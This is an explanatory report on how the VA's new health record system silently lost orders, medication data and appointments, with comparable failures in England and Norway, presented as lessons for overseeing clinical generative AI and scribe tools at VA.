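# What the VA's health record rollout teaches about overseeing clinical AI

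## The VA's new record system and the AI tools its clinicians now use

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than nine million veterans through some 170 medical centers and their clinics. In October 2020 it began replacing the software its hospitals use to keep patient records and place orders. The new system lost orders, patients were harmed, and VA paused the rollout to more hospitals for about three years, resuming in April 2026. Meanwhile, VA began giving its clinicians generative AI, software that writes new text on request. Chatbots summarize a patient's chart, and other tools turn a recorded conversation into a visit note. Auditors, inspectors and congressional committees have documented the record system's problems at length, but the AI has had far less scrutiny. The rollout is therefore good evidence of how a large public agency handles new software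 that affects patients, and of what it should have in place before it spreads clinical AI across its hospitals.

### What a health record system does

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which clinicians read and write patient records and place orders. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026) lists its usual contents, which include progress notes, medications, vital signs, immunizations, laboratory data and radiology reports. The ordering function matters more here. When doctors want a blood test, scan, drug or specialist appointment for a patient, they fill in and sign an order on the screen, and the software sends it to the on-screen list used by the staff who will carry it out. If the order never reaches the right list, those staff don't know it exists, and the doctor, who saw the order go through, has no particular reason to check.

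VA's older record system, VistA, has been in use for more than 30 years. Harris, who directs information technology audits at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, says VistA is costly to maintain and poor at exchanging records with the military and with private doctors who treat veterans. VA had tried three times since 2001 to modernize it and abandoned each attempt. In June 2017, VA chose the commercial product that the Department of Defense was already installing, so that one record could follow a person from military service into veterans' care. It signed a contract with the supplier, Cerner, in May 2018, and Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022. VA calls its version the Federal EHR. The Department of Defense, which runs the same product in a different configuration, finished its rollout in March 2024, while VA's was at a standstill.

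### Who runs the rollout and who checks it

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs VA's hospitals and clinics, and its staff use the software. A separate office, the Electronic Health Record Modernization (EHRM) Integration Office, manages the move to the new system and coordinates with VHA's clinical experts and with staff at each site. The witness list for *VA Accountability and Transparency* (2026), a November hearing of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, gives the program's executive director as Neil Evans, a physician. Oracle Health supplies and hosts the system. *Oracle breakdown of VA EHRM contract increase released by House panel* (Will, 2026) reports that the company has also kept the long-term maintenance, which VA was supposed to take over under the original contract.

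VHA's National Center for Patient Safety collects and analyses reports of harm. It also gathers reports of close calls, events that could have harmed a patient but did not, by chance or because someone stepped in. Staff file both through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. VHA shares that system with the Defense Health Agency, its military counterpart, and has to ask that agency for any new category on the form.

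Two watchdogs examine all this from outside the program. VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) is part of the department but works independently of its management, and its healthcare inspectors interview staff and read internal documents. GAO answers to Congress. Both publish findings and recommendations and then follow up, but neither can order VA to act. Between June 2020 and March 2025, GAO made 18 recommendations about the new record system, and VA had not fully implemented 11 of them as of November 2026.

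Responsibility for AI is looser. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes two small teams that coordinated AI for health care in 2025 without any formal governance relationship. One was the Chief AI Officer's staff in VA's technology office, and the other was VHA's National AI Institute. VHA program offices and hospital staff might consult these teams, but they could develop or buy AI without approval from either.

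### The rollout so far

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | VA signs the contract with Cerner |
| October 2020 | First go-live (the day a site switches to the new system), in Spokane, Washington |
| 2021 | VA reviews the program and holds back further go-lives |
| March to June 2022 | Four more sites: Walla Walla, Washington; Columbus, Ohio; Roseburg and White City, Oregon |
| April 2023 | VA halts expansion after complaints from veterans and clinicians |
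| March 2024 | North Chicago goes live as an exception, at a hospital that VA runs jointly with the Department of Defense |
| December 2024 | VA announces planning for a restart in Michigan |
| 11 April 2026 | Ann Arbor, Battle Creek, Detroit and Saginaw, Michigan, go live |
| June 2026 | Four medical centers in Ohio and Kentucky follow |
| End of 2026 | 13 sites have gone live in the year, in four waves |
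| 2027 (planned) | 26 more sites, the first four in January |
| November 2031 (planned) | All 170 medical centers on the new system |

VA stopped adding sites in 2023, but the hospitals that already had the system kept using it. Olsen (2026), in *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*, describes the years before deployment resumed as time to fix technical issues and errors.

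The rollout sped up in 2026. VA took 41 months to bring its first six sites live, then brought 13 more live in six months, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, GAO's statement to the Senate on 18 November 2026, which has the same title as Harris's earlier statement. GAO attributed the speed to standardized processes and workflows. The 2026 sites account for more than 780,000 veterans and 42,000 clinicians and other staff, according to VA figures in EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026). Even so, only 19 of about 170 medical centers now use the Federal EHR. If 2027 goes to plan, VA will have to bring about 32 sites live in each following year to finish by November 2031.

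VA officials told GAO that the four Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets, and concluded that the sites could serve veterans about as well as before. EconoTimes notes that GAO had not assessed whether the measures were valid or the data reliable, and that VA had not finished its survey of user satisfaction. For now, the case for doubling the yearly number of go-lives is based on VA's own measures at four of 13 hospitals. Those measures show no sign of a repeat of 2020, but they are limited evidence for expanding that quickly.

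### The chat tools

VA gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, neither built for clinical use, and permits staff to enter patient information into both. VA GPT is the department's own tool, which MeriTalk describes as a chat interface on VA's internal network, available to all employees. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is a commercial product that VA also provides to all staff. With either tool, a clinician pastes in clinical material, such as a visit transcript or a set of old notes, and adds an instruction, or prompt. The tool then writes a new text from them. When the OIG did its review, neither tool could search the web, so their general knowledge was out of date. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can now do so.

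The best evidence of what clinicians ask these tools to do is a small sample of 135 prompts reviewed by the OIG's inspectors. The prompts came from an application that two VHA employees had built so colleagues could share them. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing patient care and six for other purposes. People who upload prompts are presumably keener on the tools than most, so the proportions may not hold across the staff. Still, the main clinical use is clearly to write text for the patient's record, where the next clinician will read it and may act on it.

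VA cannot say how many clinicians use the chat tools for clinical care and documentation. The OIG found no way to measure how widely staff use them for these purposes, so it relied on proxies. Over 90 days from October 2025, the Chief AI Officer's discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users, and the National AI Institute's site had 4,835. Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, reports that more than 50,000 personnel use commercial AI products. That figure includes Copilot Chat but also Grammarly, meeting transcription and GitHub Copilot, a tool for programmers. None of these counts separates clinical use from other uses.

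In its AI strategy, VA (2025) estimated that the VA GPT pilot saved each user about 10 hours a month. In September 2026, VA's acting chief AI officer, Kimberly McManus, said some employees were saving up to six hours a week with general-purpose tools, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*. These figures cover employees in general and don't measure how often the tools make mistakes.

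### The ambient scribe

An ambient AI scribe listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note, which doctors otherwise type themselves during the appointment or after hours. VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System introduced the tool for primary care in March 2026, and its *Transforming care through conversation VA's Ambient AI Scribe initiative* (2026) promised patients a provider who could attend to the conversation instead of the computer. VA classes the scribe as high-impact AI, the US government's label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including on health and safety. It had not classed the chat tools that way, although many of the prompts in the OIG's sample used them for a similar job.

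VA found its suppliers through the AI Tech Sprint, a competition it launched in 2023. It first planned to test products from Abridge, a start-up, and Microsoft-owned Nuance, but Knowtex replaced Nuance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*. The pilot began in October 2025 at 10 medical centers. ExecutiveBiz reported that two contractors, Rise8 and Thoughtworks, would then extend it to more than 130. Rise8, which has a commercial interest in the program, said the initial findings showed strong approval from clinicians and veterans.

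About 4,000 VA personnel were using the scribe by mid-2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*. In September VA was preparing to expand its use gradually under a department-wide contract, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026). Eight days later Abridge announced that it had won a place on a five-year, multi-vendor contract worth up to $775.72 million. According to the announcement, as reported in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (Pennic, 2026), Abridge's product is in more than 75 VA medical centers, in primary care, a dozen specialties and the regional hubs that provide care by video. It runs on both VistA and the Federal EHR, so hospitals can use it before they switch to the Federal EHR.

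These numbers come from a vendor and leave out Knowtex, so total use may be higher. Judging by them and the figure of 4,000 users, many hospitals seem to have the tool, with perhaps 50 users in each. That could change quickly, because medical centers and regional networks can place their own orders under the contract. The vendor, timing and number of users may therefore differ from one hospital to the next.

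### AI inside the new record system

The Federal EHR also has its own AI tool, Oracle's Clinical AI Agent, which drafts notes from the conversation in the room. An Oracle spokesperson told Will that the company had let several VA medical centers try it free for some months, and that VA had then chosen to include it in future deployments. Part of the recent increase in the contract's ceiling pays for it. If VA follows through, hospitals that go live from 2027 could receive a new record system and a new AI assistant from the same company at about the same time, and staff who find something missing from a chart would have to consider both as possible causes.

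VA must publish an inventory of its AI uses each year, which gives the widest view of AI at the department. The 2025 edition, published at the end of January 2026, has 367 entries. The 2024 edition had 227, and VA has moved to retire almost a third of those, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). VA classes 215 of the 367 as high-impact. Health care is the largest category, and it includes tools other than chatbots, such as software that analyses medical images or estimates a patient's risk of disease. It is safer to read 367 as a count of entries at various stages than of tools now in use. Oliverio writes of 367 uses in operation, but Nextgov/FCW describes them as uses that VA is looking to bring in, and the inventory tracks safeguards such as testing and monitoring only for high-impact systems already deployed.

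A hospital's switch to the Federal EHR has a date and an office in charge, and GAO counts the sites, but no such date marks when a clinic starts drafting its notes in Copilot Chat. The OIG found that VA could not identify afterward which notes AI had helped write. Its inspectors searched the patient safety reporting system and found no mention of AI. Perhaps nothing had gone wrong, but staff also had no category for reporting AI problems. McManus has a fair point that "there is risk of not deploying technology", since typing takes doctors away from patients. But VA has already scaled one system before it could tell which orders were going missing, and veterans were harmed. That raises the question of what an agency must be able to see, stop and report before it scales tools like these.

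## How the new system lost orders, appointments and medication data

The hospital in Spokane switched to the Federal EHR on 24 October 2020. Within days, its doctors were signing orders that their screens showed as sent but nobody received. VA's inspectors later documented two more faults that staff could not see as they worked. One corrupted the medication data that VA hospitals share. The other kept missed appointments off the list schedulers use to rebook patients, and a veteran in Columbus died after one of those missed appointments. The inspectors published dates, counts and patient histories for all three faults.

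### How an order reached the unknown queue

A clinician ordering care in the Federal EHR also has to choose where it will happen, from a drop-down list of clinics and departments. The software can deliver the order only if someone has already linked that type of order to that location. Cerner set up the links. In Spokane, however, the list offered every location at the hospital, including those with no link to the order on the screen. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022) sets out what happened when a clinician chose one of them:

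1. The clinician fills in the order, for example for a follow-up visit in four weeks, and picks a clinic that has no link to it.
2. The software accepts the signed order and shows it as successfully entered.
3. Because it has no route to the clinic, the software files the order in a separate list, the unknown queue.
4. The clinic's schedulers see nothing new on their own list, so nobody calls the patient.
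5. No alert goes back to the clinician.

The queue had a reasonable purpose, since software that handles thousands of orders will sometimes fail to deliver one, and it is better to keep that order somewhere than to drop it. Cerner offers the queue to all its customers, and some were describing difficulties with it on a user forum as early as 2014. The queue protects patients only if someone checks it, but Spokane's clinicians did not know it existed, because Cerner had not told them, and they did not have access to it. In a briefing, a VHA leader compared this to a post office that stuffs undeliverable mail behind a bush instead of returning it to the sender's mailbox.

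VistA, which the new system replaced, handled the same mistake more safely. If an order was invalid, VistA alerted the clinician and would not let them sign it, according to an expert on its ordering function whom the OIG consulted. The clinician who had made the mistake could then correct it on the spot.

### Discovery and repair

Patients were the first to notice the lost orders, when some asked the Spokane hospital why nobody had scheduled their scans. On 28 October, four days after go-live, a radiology technician reported a lost order to Cerner, and the next day Cerner's help desk found more than 2,000 others. Most hospitals would have had a similar backlog at go-live, because staff had to retype VistA's outstanding radiology orders into the new system by hand. Staff then had to enter each lost order again.

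Fixing the problem took much longer than discovering it. For more than 16 months, only Cerner could produce a list of the stranded orders. One of its employees sent the list to the hospital each day, and staff there canceled each order and re-entered it with a working location. In December 2020 the queue held 1,221 orders on average. The National Center for Patient Safety sent a team to Spokane in May 2021, and VA staff later ranked the queue among the three most serious of the 60 safety concerns the team identified. In June a VHA leader pointed out that removing the unlinked locations from the menu would keep many orders out of the queue. Cerner finished removing them in September 2021. In February 2022 it added an alert for clinicians who tried to use an unlinked location, and from 11 March 2022 VHA could run its own report on the queue. Walla Walla, the second site, went live 15 days later.

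Orders still reached the queue after these changes. VA arranged for each new site in the Pacific Northwest to have one person checking it daily and two as backup. On 16 May 2022, VA OIG ran the report and found 206 orders waiting across VA's sites. A VHA leader told Cerner that month that its fixes had not fully worked, and in June the inspectors again found far more orders in the queue than the program office had reported to them. In early July, the National Center for Patient Safety warned that a growing number of orders for mental health telehealth visits were going to the queue. VA OIG closed its recommendation on the queue as implemented in February 2023, 27 months after the technician's report. By March 2024 VA had dealt with the problem, according to Nextgov's *Issues with VA's new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024).

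### What the lost orders did to patients

In Spokane, the system failed to deliver 11,043 orders from its launch through June 2021. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology, mostly x-rays. The other 2,512 included orders for follow-up appointments, heart tracings and referrals.

VHA's clinicians reviewed 1,286 orders from the queue and identified 149 events in which a delay had harmed a patient. They classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. That is about one harm event for every nine orders reviewed, but the same rate can't be assumed for all 11,043 orders, because the reviewers may have begun with those most likely to matter. VA OIG did not verify VHA's figures.

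One of the two major cases was a homeless veteran in their 60s with a history of depression, who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist in Spokane restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The plan was sensible, but the order went to the unknown queue and no one scheduled the visit. Nothing on the screen showed the psychiatrist that this had happened. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called the Veterans Crisis Line from a park, reporting suicidal thoughts and a plan to act on them. Emergency services took the patient to a non-VA hospital, which admitted them to its mental health unit.

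The cases labeled minor were more serious than the label suggests. In March 2021 a primary care provider ordered diabetes treatment and education for a patient whose diabetes was uncontrolled, but the order went to the queue. In April 2022 a new primary care provider again described the diabetes as uncontrolled and diagnosed chronic kidney disease resulting from it. The intended clinic did not see the patient until May 2022, after a new order. VHA's categories depend on injury and extra care at the time, so they can understate how much a long gap in treatment harms a patient with a chronic illness.

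The first round of review took more than 400 hours, and physicians spent almost 56 more reviewing some of the orders again. Hospital staff then spent an estimated 597 hours reviewing the cases and carrying out the orders. In total, the work took nearly 50 minutes per order. Routine monitoring of the queue afterward took Spokane's staff about 165 hours between November 2021 and early May 2022.

### VA's objections to the count

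VA accepted both of the OIG's recommendations but disputed much of the report. In a 6 July 2022 memo, which the OIG published with its replies, Deputy Secretary Donald Remy wrote that the draft contained material errors or omissions.

Remy attributed unfilled orders mainly to human error, such as mistyped data, and described the queue as a failsafe that worked as Cerner had designed it. The OIG dropped the word "dysfunction" from its final version and agreed that the queue functioned as intended, but held that the design had led to harm. It rejected the explanation of human error because the software had accepted signatures on orders it could not deliver and had indicated to clinicians that nothing was wrong. The OIG has the stronger argument. Clinicians did choose the wrong locations, but the menu should not have offered them, and the first remedies on Remy's own list are a program that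 filters the menu and an alert for bad locations.

His objection about radiology is harder to dismiss. He wrote that most VA hospitals, including Spokane, do not let clinicians schedule radiology, so the radiology orders in the queue were ones clinicians had created by mistake for walk-in patients and should not be counted as unfilled. The OIG answered that it had reported the correct number of orders sent to the queue and that radiology staff had to deal with every one. Both points are true, but they do not show how many patients went without a scan, because an order could stay in the queue after the patient had been scanned.

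Walk-ins cannot explain all the radiology orders, because the OIG reports that the fault came to light when patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The roughly 2,000 orders that Cerner found the next day were ones that staff had carried over from VistA. However, radiology staff with a particular level of access could find unprocessed orders in a "virtual room" in the software and so recover them. The evidence does not show how many of the 8,531 led to delayed or missed care. A reasonable reading is that the software misdirected 11,043 orders, and that VA itself accepted that 2,512 had gone unfilled. Even the lower figure averages about ten orders a day at one hospital over eight months.

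Remy also wrote that the 2,512 orders reflected a six-week interval in which staff did not manage the queue and Cerner did not remind them to. The patients' histories don't fit that account. Besides the diabetes order of March 2021, the queue also held an order from early December 2020 for a patient who needed measuring for compression stockings. In late May 2021, that patient came to urgent care with worse swelling, still without the stockings. The two orders were lost about three months apart, and both went unfilled for months.

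Finally, Remy asked how many orders went unfilled under VistA and how much work it took to correct them. The OIG declined to provide this baseline, saying that VistA does not let a clinician sign an invalid order. That is a good answer for this fault, because VistA had no signed but undeliverable orders of this kind to count. But staff using VistA can still overlook an order that arrives, or fail to reach the patient. Without a figure for how often that happened, nobody can say how much worse the new system was overall. VA could have collected one in Spokane before go-live, or afterward at the many hospitals still using VistA, but Remy's memo offered none.

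### Wrong medication codes in a shared database

Veterans can get care at any VA hospital, so the two record systems have to exchange information for as long as VA runs both. They share medication data through the Health Data Repository, a central database that holds prescriptions and allergies from every site and identifies each drug by a code. When a clinician at a VistA hospital prescribes a drug, VistA looks up the codes for the patient's other medications there and warns of dangerous interactions, allergies and duplicates. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) explains how those warnings became unreliable for patients who had also been prescribed drugs at a Federal EHR hospital.

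An error in Oracle's code attached the wrong drug codes to some prescriptions as they were sent to the database. It occurred when VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80 percent of outpatient prescriptions, processed two prescriptions together. Patients received the right drugs and the Federal EHR's own records were correct, but the copy in the database was wrong. The people at risk of acting on the wrong codes therefore worked at other hospitals and used different software, while staff at the hospitals that had issued the prescriptions saw correct records.

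The error went undetected for 29 months, from Spokane's go-live until 31 March 2023. That day a clinician at a VistA hospital received a warning about two drugs that staff there realized do not interact. VA's specialists traced the warning to the database within hours, and Oracle corrected its code on 7 April. The discovery involved some luck, because the error had set off a false warning, which clinicians may question. A wrong code can also prevent a real warning, and nothing on the screen would show clinicians that it was missing.

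Oracle's correction applied only to new prescriptions. In December 2023 the database still held wrong codes for about 120,000 patients. About 67,000 of them had received care and prescriptions at VistA hospitals, and VHA did not know whether any had come to harm. VHA's pharmacy council had asked Oracle to resend the correct data, but withdrew the request in November 2023 because it expected the old prescriptions to all expire by April 2024. The council was right about that, but for a full year after the repair it left patients with records that VA knew to be wrong.

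Meanwhile, investigators had found other errors in the same data, including missing and duplicate prescriptions. In June 2023 the National Center for Patient Safety warned hospitals that VistA might show discontinued drugs as current, and that allergy warnings might fail to appear or might appear for the wrong drug. VA had no fix for these errors yet and could not tell which patients they affected, so VHA treated everyone with a prescription or an allergy on record at a Federal EHR hospital as at risk. About 190,000 patients had a prescription and 126,000 had an allergy. Because 68,000 had both, the total was nearly 250,000.

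Case (2024) gave the total of 250,000 to a House subcommittee in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* in February 2024, a month before the full report came out. That total counts people whose data might have been wrong and who would have been in danger only if they also sought care at a VistA hospital. VA OIG's conclusion loosely describes all 250,000 as affected patients who had received care at such a hospital, but its detailed findings support a smaller claim. For the wrong drug codes, the best estimate of the number exposed is 67,000, and the OIG gives no equivalent for the other errors.

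In one case in spring 2023, a veteran from Columbus entered a residential treatment program at a VistA hospital. Because of a brain injury, the patient could not make enough of the hormone cortisol and needed to take prednisone as a replacement every day for life. The patient's most recent prescription, about a month old, was missing from the data that the program's pharmacist saw. The patient therefore appeared to have finished taking prednisone at least three months earlier, and the staff did not order it. Another drug on the list set off a false interaction warning, which a nurse practitioner overrode.

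On the fifth day the patient became withdrawn, then angry, and felt faint. The patient told a nurse that they needed more prednisone, and the nurse replied that it was not on the list. Struggling to focus, the patient eventually found the prescription on a personal phone, and an emergency room provided the drug that day. The prescription had been available all along in a separate read-only viewer that shows records from both systems, but the staff had no particular reason to open it.

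Oracle had tested the connection between the systems, following a plan from VA's EHRM Integration Office. The plan covered transmission from the Federal EHR to the database but not what a clinician using VistA would then see. Once the errors were known, VHA asked clinicians at the 166 medical centers on VistA to check for drug interactions by hand whenever they prescribed for a patient from a Federal EHR site. Some veterans take 10 to 20 medications, which makes the check slow and easy to get wrong. VHA had no process to confirm that clinicians had received the instructions or were following them.

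VA eventually completed the work, according to VA OIG, which closed its recommendations on patient notification in November 2024, data correction in February 2025 and reviews for patient harm in May 2025. Drug interactions have remained a concern. At a U.S. House hearing before the Michigan hospitals went live in 2026, a member said VA pharmacists still found the tools for monitoring them "a major pain point".

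### The missed appointment in Columbus

When a patient misses an appointment, a scheduler marks it in the Federal EHR as a "no show". The software should then add the patient to a request queue, which prompts schedulers to try to rebook. For missed mental health appointments, VHA required three phone calls on separate days and a letter. VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) examines a case in which a scheduler marked the missed appointment correctly but the software never added the patient to the queue.

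The patient had a history of depression, suicide attempts and inhalant use. They returned to the Columbus clinic for mental health care in spring 2022, after more than ten months without contact. The OIG counts days from that return to protect the patient's privacy.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The patient sees a psychologist, who asks for another visit in two weeks |
| 14 | The patient misses that visit; staff leave two voicemails and send a letter |
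| 45 | A scheduler calls and writes about a separate missed visit, to primary care |
| 56 | The patient dies of an accidental inhalant overdose |
| 64 | An administrator reports to Oracle that canceled and missed appointments are not reaching the queue |
| 100 | The administrator confirms that new entries now arrive, and is still waiting for a list of the patients affected |
| 121 | Hospital leaders receive the list and begin a clinical review |
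| 135 | Oracle records the fault as resolved |
| 136 | The hospital records a funeral home's report of the death |
| 141 | The hospital's risk manager tells leaders that the review has identified the death |

The OIG concluded that the lack of further calls "may have contributed" to the patient's withdrawal from treatment, relapse and death. The report's full title is less cautious, stating that the scheduling error and inadequate mental health care contributed to the death. The care had serious weaknesses apart from the scheduling error. The inspectors found that the psychologist did not thoroughly evaluate or address the patient's severe depression, and that a nurse practitioner did not ask why the patient wanted to restart medication. Staff had also failed to send the supportive letters that patients should regularly receive after VA lifts a high-risk flag for suicide.

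It is uncertain whether more calls would have changed the outcome. In 2021 staff tried for months to reach this patient by phone, letter and a home visit, mostly without success. But by 2022 the patient had returned voluntarily and attended the first appointment, which makes it more plausible that a second or third call would have got through. The evidence supports only the claim that the fault took away that chance.

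In May 2022, after this missed appointment, VHA's scheduling office cut the required number of attempts to contact patients who missed mental health visits to two at Federal EHR sites. VistA sites still had to make three calls and send a letter. The responsible director told inspectors that the new software did not readily track contact attempts for a given appointment, and that the change was to "make this workable". The director had not discussed it with VHA's mental health leaders. VA OIG did not close its recommendation to standardize the rule until May 2026, nearly four weeks after the Michigan hospitals began using the new system.

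### What the three faults have in common

Each was a silent failure, which looks like success to the person using the system. The doctor in Spokane saw a signed order, the Columbus scheduler saw an appointment marked as missed, and the pharmacist in the prednisone case saw an ordinary medication list. The technical causes differed. Orders in Spokane went to the unknown queue, which nobody was checking. In Columbus, entries failed to reach the list that schedulers worked from. The medication data arrived on time but was wrong. Daily checks of the unknown queue, VA's main remedy in Spokane, could not have caught either of the other faults.

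Nurses in Columbus who were reviewing patients' medications clicked a button labeled "complete", believing that it marked the review as finished. The button instead made the medication order inactive, and the software did not notify the prescriber. The VA Office of Inspector General reported that staff had unintentionally canceled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients by the time they understood what the button did.

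Nobody routinely compared what one part of the system sent with what another received, a check known as reconciliation. In Spokane, comparing the number of orders signed with the number received would have shown a large gap in the first week. In Columbus, staff could have compared the appointments marked "no show" with the entries in the request queue. The medication fault needed a closer check, because the right number of prescriptions could arrive with the wrong drug codes. Someone would have had to compare a sample of patients' prescriptions in the Federal EHR with what VistA showed.

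Without such checks, how quickly a fault came to light depended on whether anyone was expecting the thing that had gone missing. Patients who need a scan expect a call about it, and the unknown queue came to light in four days. Nobody expects a particular drug warning, and the wrong codes lasted 29 months. The missed-appointment fault fell in between, since patients who have drifted away from treatment are unlikely to ask why the clinic hasn't called.

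Fixing the software also did little for patients already affected. Oracle stopped sending wrong drug codes within a week, but the OIG was not satisfied that VA had notified patients until 19 months later. In Columbus, the list of affected patients arrived 57 days after the administrator's report. In Spokane, VHA began its clinical review about eight months after the technician's report. Finding those patients was a separate job, and each time it took far too long, given that some might still have been waiting for care.

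In the meantime, VA relied on its staff to be more careful, and sometimes on an additional list. The Federal EHR's "displaced appointment queue" is meant to list patients whose appointments need rebooking because a provider's schedule has changed. In 2022, the Columbus administrator reported that entries were reaching the queue again, but in February 2024 Case told Congress that some appointments never reached it and others disappeared from it. VA's EHRM Integration Office described the queue as a safety net and said it would stay empty if schedulers followed the rules, but inspectors found that schedulers were using it to decide whom to rebook.

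## What carries over from record software to clinical AI, and what does not

VA is an unusual customer for record software because of its size and the age of the system it was replacing. But hospitals in England and Norway have lost clinical messages in much the same way as VA did, which suggests that such faults are not peculiar to VA. If they were, they would be a poor guide to other agencies' software, let alone to AI.

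### Unsent letters in England

In September 2023 Newcastle Hospitals, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in the north of England, found documents in its record system that it may never have sent to patients' family doctors, and began reviewing 24,000 of them. They included discharge summaries and clinic letters and went back five years. According to The Independent's *Hospital trust blames IT error for losing 24,000 doctors' letters*, one member of staff drafted a letter and a second clinician had to sign it off before it went out. If the sign-off went wrong, the letter stayed in a folder in a senior doctor's account. The backlog from the previous year alone was 6,000 letters.

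The trust had used its Cerner system since 2009, according to UKAuthority's *Regulator criticises use of digital systems at Newcastle Hospitals trust*, so the system's newness does not explain the problem. VA later chose Cerner too, so Newcastle is a less independent comparison than it looks. But the two faults worked differently, because Spokane's lost orders had no route to the clinic, while Newcastle's letters had one but still needed a signature.

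The trust searched for the letters only after the Care Quality Commission (CQC), England's health care regulator, wrote to it. The CQC told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that staff had reported that delayed letters were putting patients at risk. The 24,000 figure overstates the number of missing letters because it includes internal documents, and the trust put the total at under 0.3 percent of its patient contacts. The letters also cannot account for the trust's drop from "outstanding" to "requires improvement" in the CQC's *CQC tells Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust to make improvements* (2024), because those inspections also covered surgery, children's services and emergency care.

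Nottingham's hospitals had a much larger backlog of 400,000 unsent letters and documents, most from 2008 onward, according to the BBC's *Nottingham University Hospitals Trust failed to send 400,000 letters*. There too, letters awaiting sign-off went into a folder that few staff knew existed. The trust dealt with it as a serious incident in 2017, but when the BBC asked, the CQC said it was unaware of the matter. At another English trust, a design fault in a different record system, Lorenzo, left more than 14,000 patients without appointment letters, as HSJ's *Trust raises alarm after Lorenzo glitch fails to send 14,000 patient letters* reports.

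After the Newcastle discovery, two officials gave the region's NHS board an estimate of the wider problem. In *Clinical correspondence failures between point of care*, Smith and Evans (2024) calculated that about 15 million letters, test results and other items are sent to the region's family doctors each year and that 0.1 percent, or 15,000, fail on the way. VA's deputy secretary asked for this kind of baseline, but VA never produced one. The estimate is rough because it is extrapolated from a single surgery, and it's hard to see how a surgery could count letters that never left the hospital. Smith and Evans also noted that such failures last because a family doctor often isn't expecting a letter by any particular date, so its absence raises no concern. They wanted suppliers to build in proof of delivery, like the ticks on a messaging app.

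### Helseplattformen in Norway

Norway had the same kind of failure with a different supplier. Helseplattformen ("the Health Platform") is a shared patient record for hospitals and municipal health services in central Norway, built on software from the American company Epic Systems. St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim switched to it on 12 November 2022. The following March, family doctors and the hospital asked about missing bone-density results. The company that runs the platform investigated and found 2,504 letters that had never gone out. Within five days, a wider search raised the total to 16,438.

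St. Olavs hospital's *Bekymringsmelding jf. helsepersonelloven § 17* (2023), a formal letter of concern to the county governor, describes a silent failure in sending letters. The software showed no error message and confirmed to senders that their letters had gone. About half were appointment letters. The company believed that 10,714 letters had reached the patient but not the doctor who was due a copy, and the hospital asked it to verify that. Staff first reviewed 152 letters containing test results and found no patient whose prognosis was at risk, because follow-up had already begun. That is somewhat reassuring, but the review covered only a small share of the letters.

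More faults followed. In July 2023, St. Olavs hospital reported that the results of 19 pathology samples and 834 imaging examinations had not reached the hospital staff who had requested them (*Oppfølging av bekymringsmelding jf. helsepersonelloven § 17*, 2023). In November, a single X-ray order failed to arrive at another hospital. After staff made spot checks, St. Olavs told the national regulator that the platform had not sent radiology referrals (*Bekymringsmelding*, 2023). A fault linked to a software upgrade then stopped referrals for 62 patients (St. Olavs hospital, *Bekymringsmelding*, 2024).

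After examining the whole project, Norway's national audit office gave it the harshest of its three grades of criticism and concluded that the rollout had threatened patient safety (Riksrevisjonen, 2024). Monthly reports of patient incidents at St. Olavs were 40 percent higher than before the switch, although most incidents had no serious consequences. The national regulator received 43 alerts about serious incidents to which the platform may have contributed. In April 2024, 84 percent of the hospital's doctors and 64 percent of its nurses thought the platform made patient safety worse. By September, the hospital judged that the risk had returned to its earlier level.

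An external review in December 2025 found the platform expensive and slow to use but credited it with better cooperation between hospitals and municipalities, according to *Helseplattformen har gjort helsepersonell mindre effektive* (2025). The next hospital trust to switch, in April 2024, had fewer initial problems, and Riksrevisjonen noted that testing, training and risk assessment had improved by then.

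VA's faults were therefore not unique to VA. It is harder to tell whether lessons from them apply to AI, but one of Epic's other products provides a good test.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Every 15 minutes the model uses data in the record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and a score above a chosen cutoff can trigger an alert to staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

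Epic reported an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check of the sepsis model. They compared its scores with which patients turned out to have sepsis across 38,455 hospitalizations at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, ignoring scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. The AUROC was 0.63. At the researchers' cutoff, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were right.

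For every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44. It also flagged about 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis, so staff had to check roughly 181 alerts to find 22 cases of sepsis. Many of those 22 would have received treatment anyway. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the whole study, only 183 had late antibiotics and were flagged by the model.

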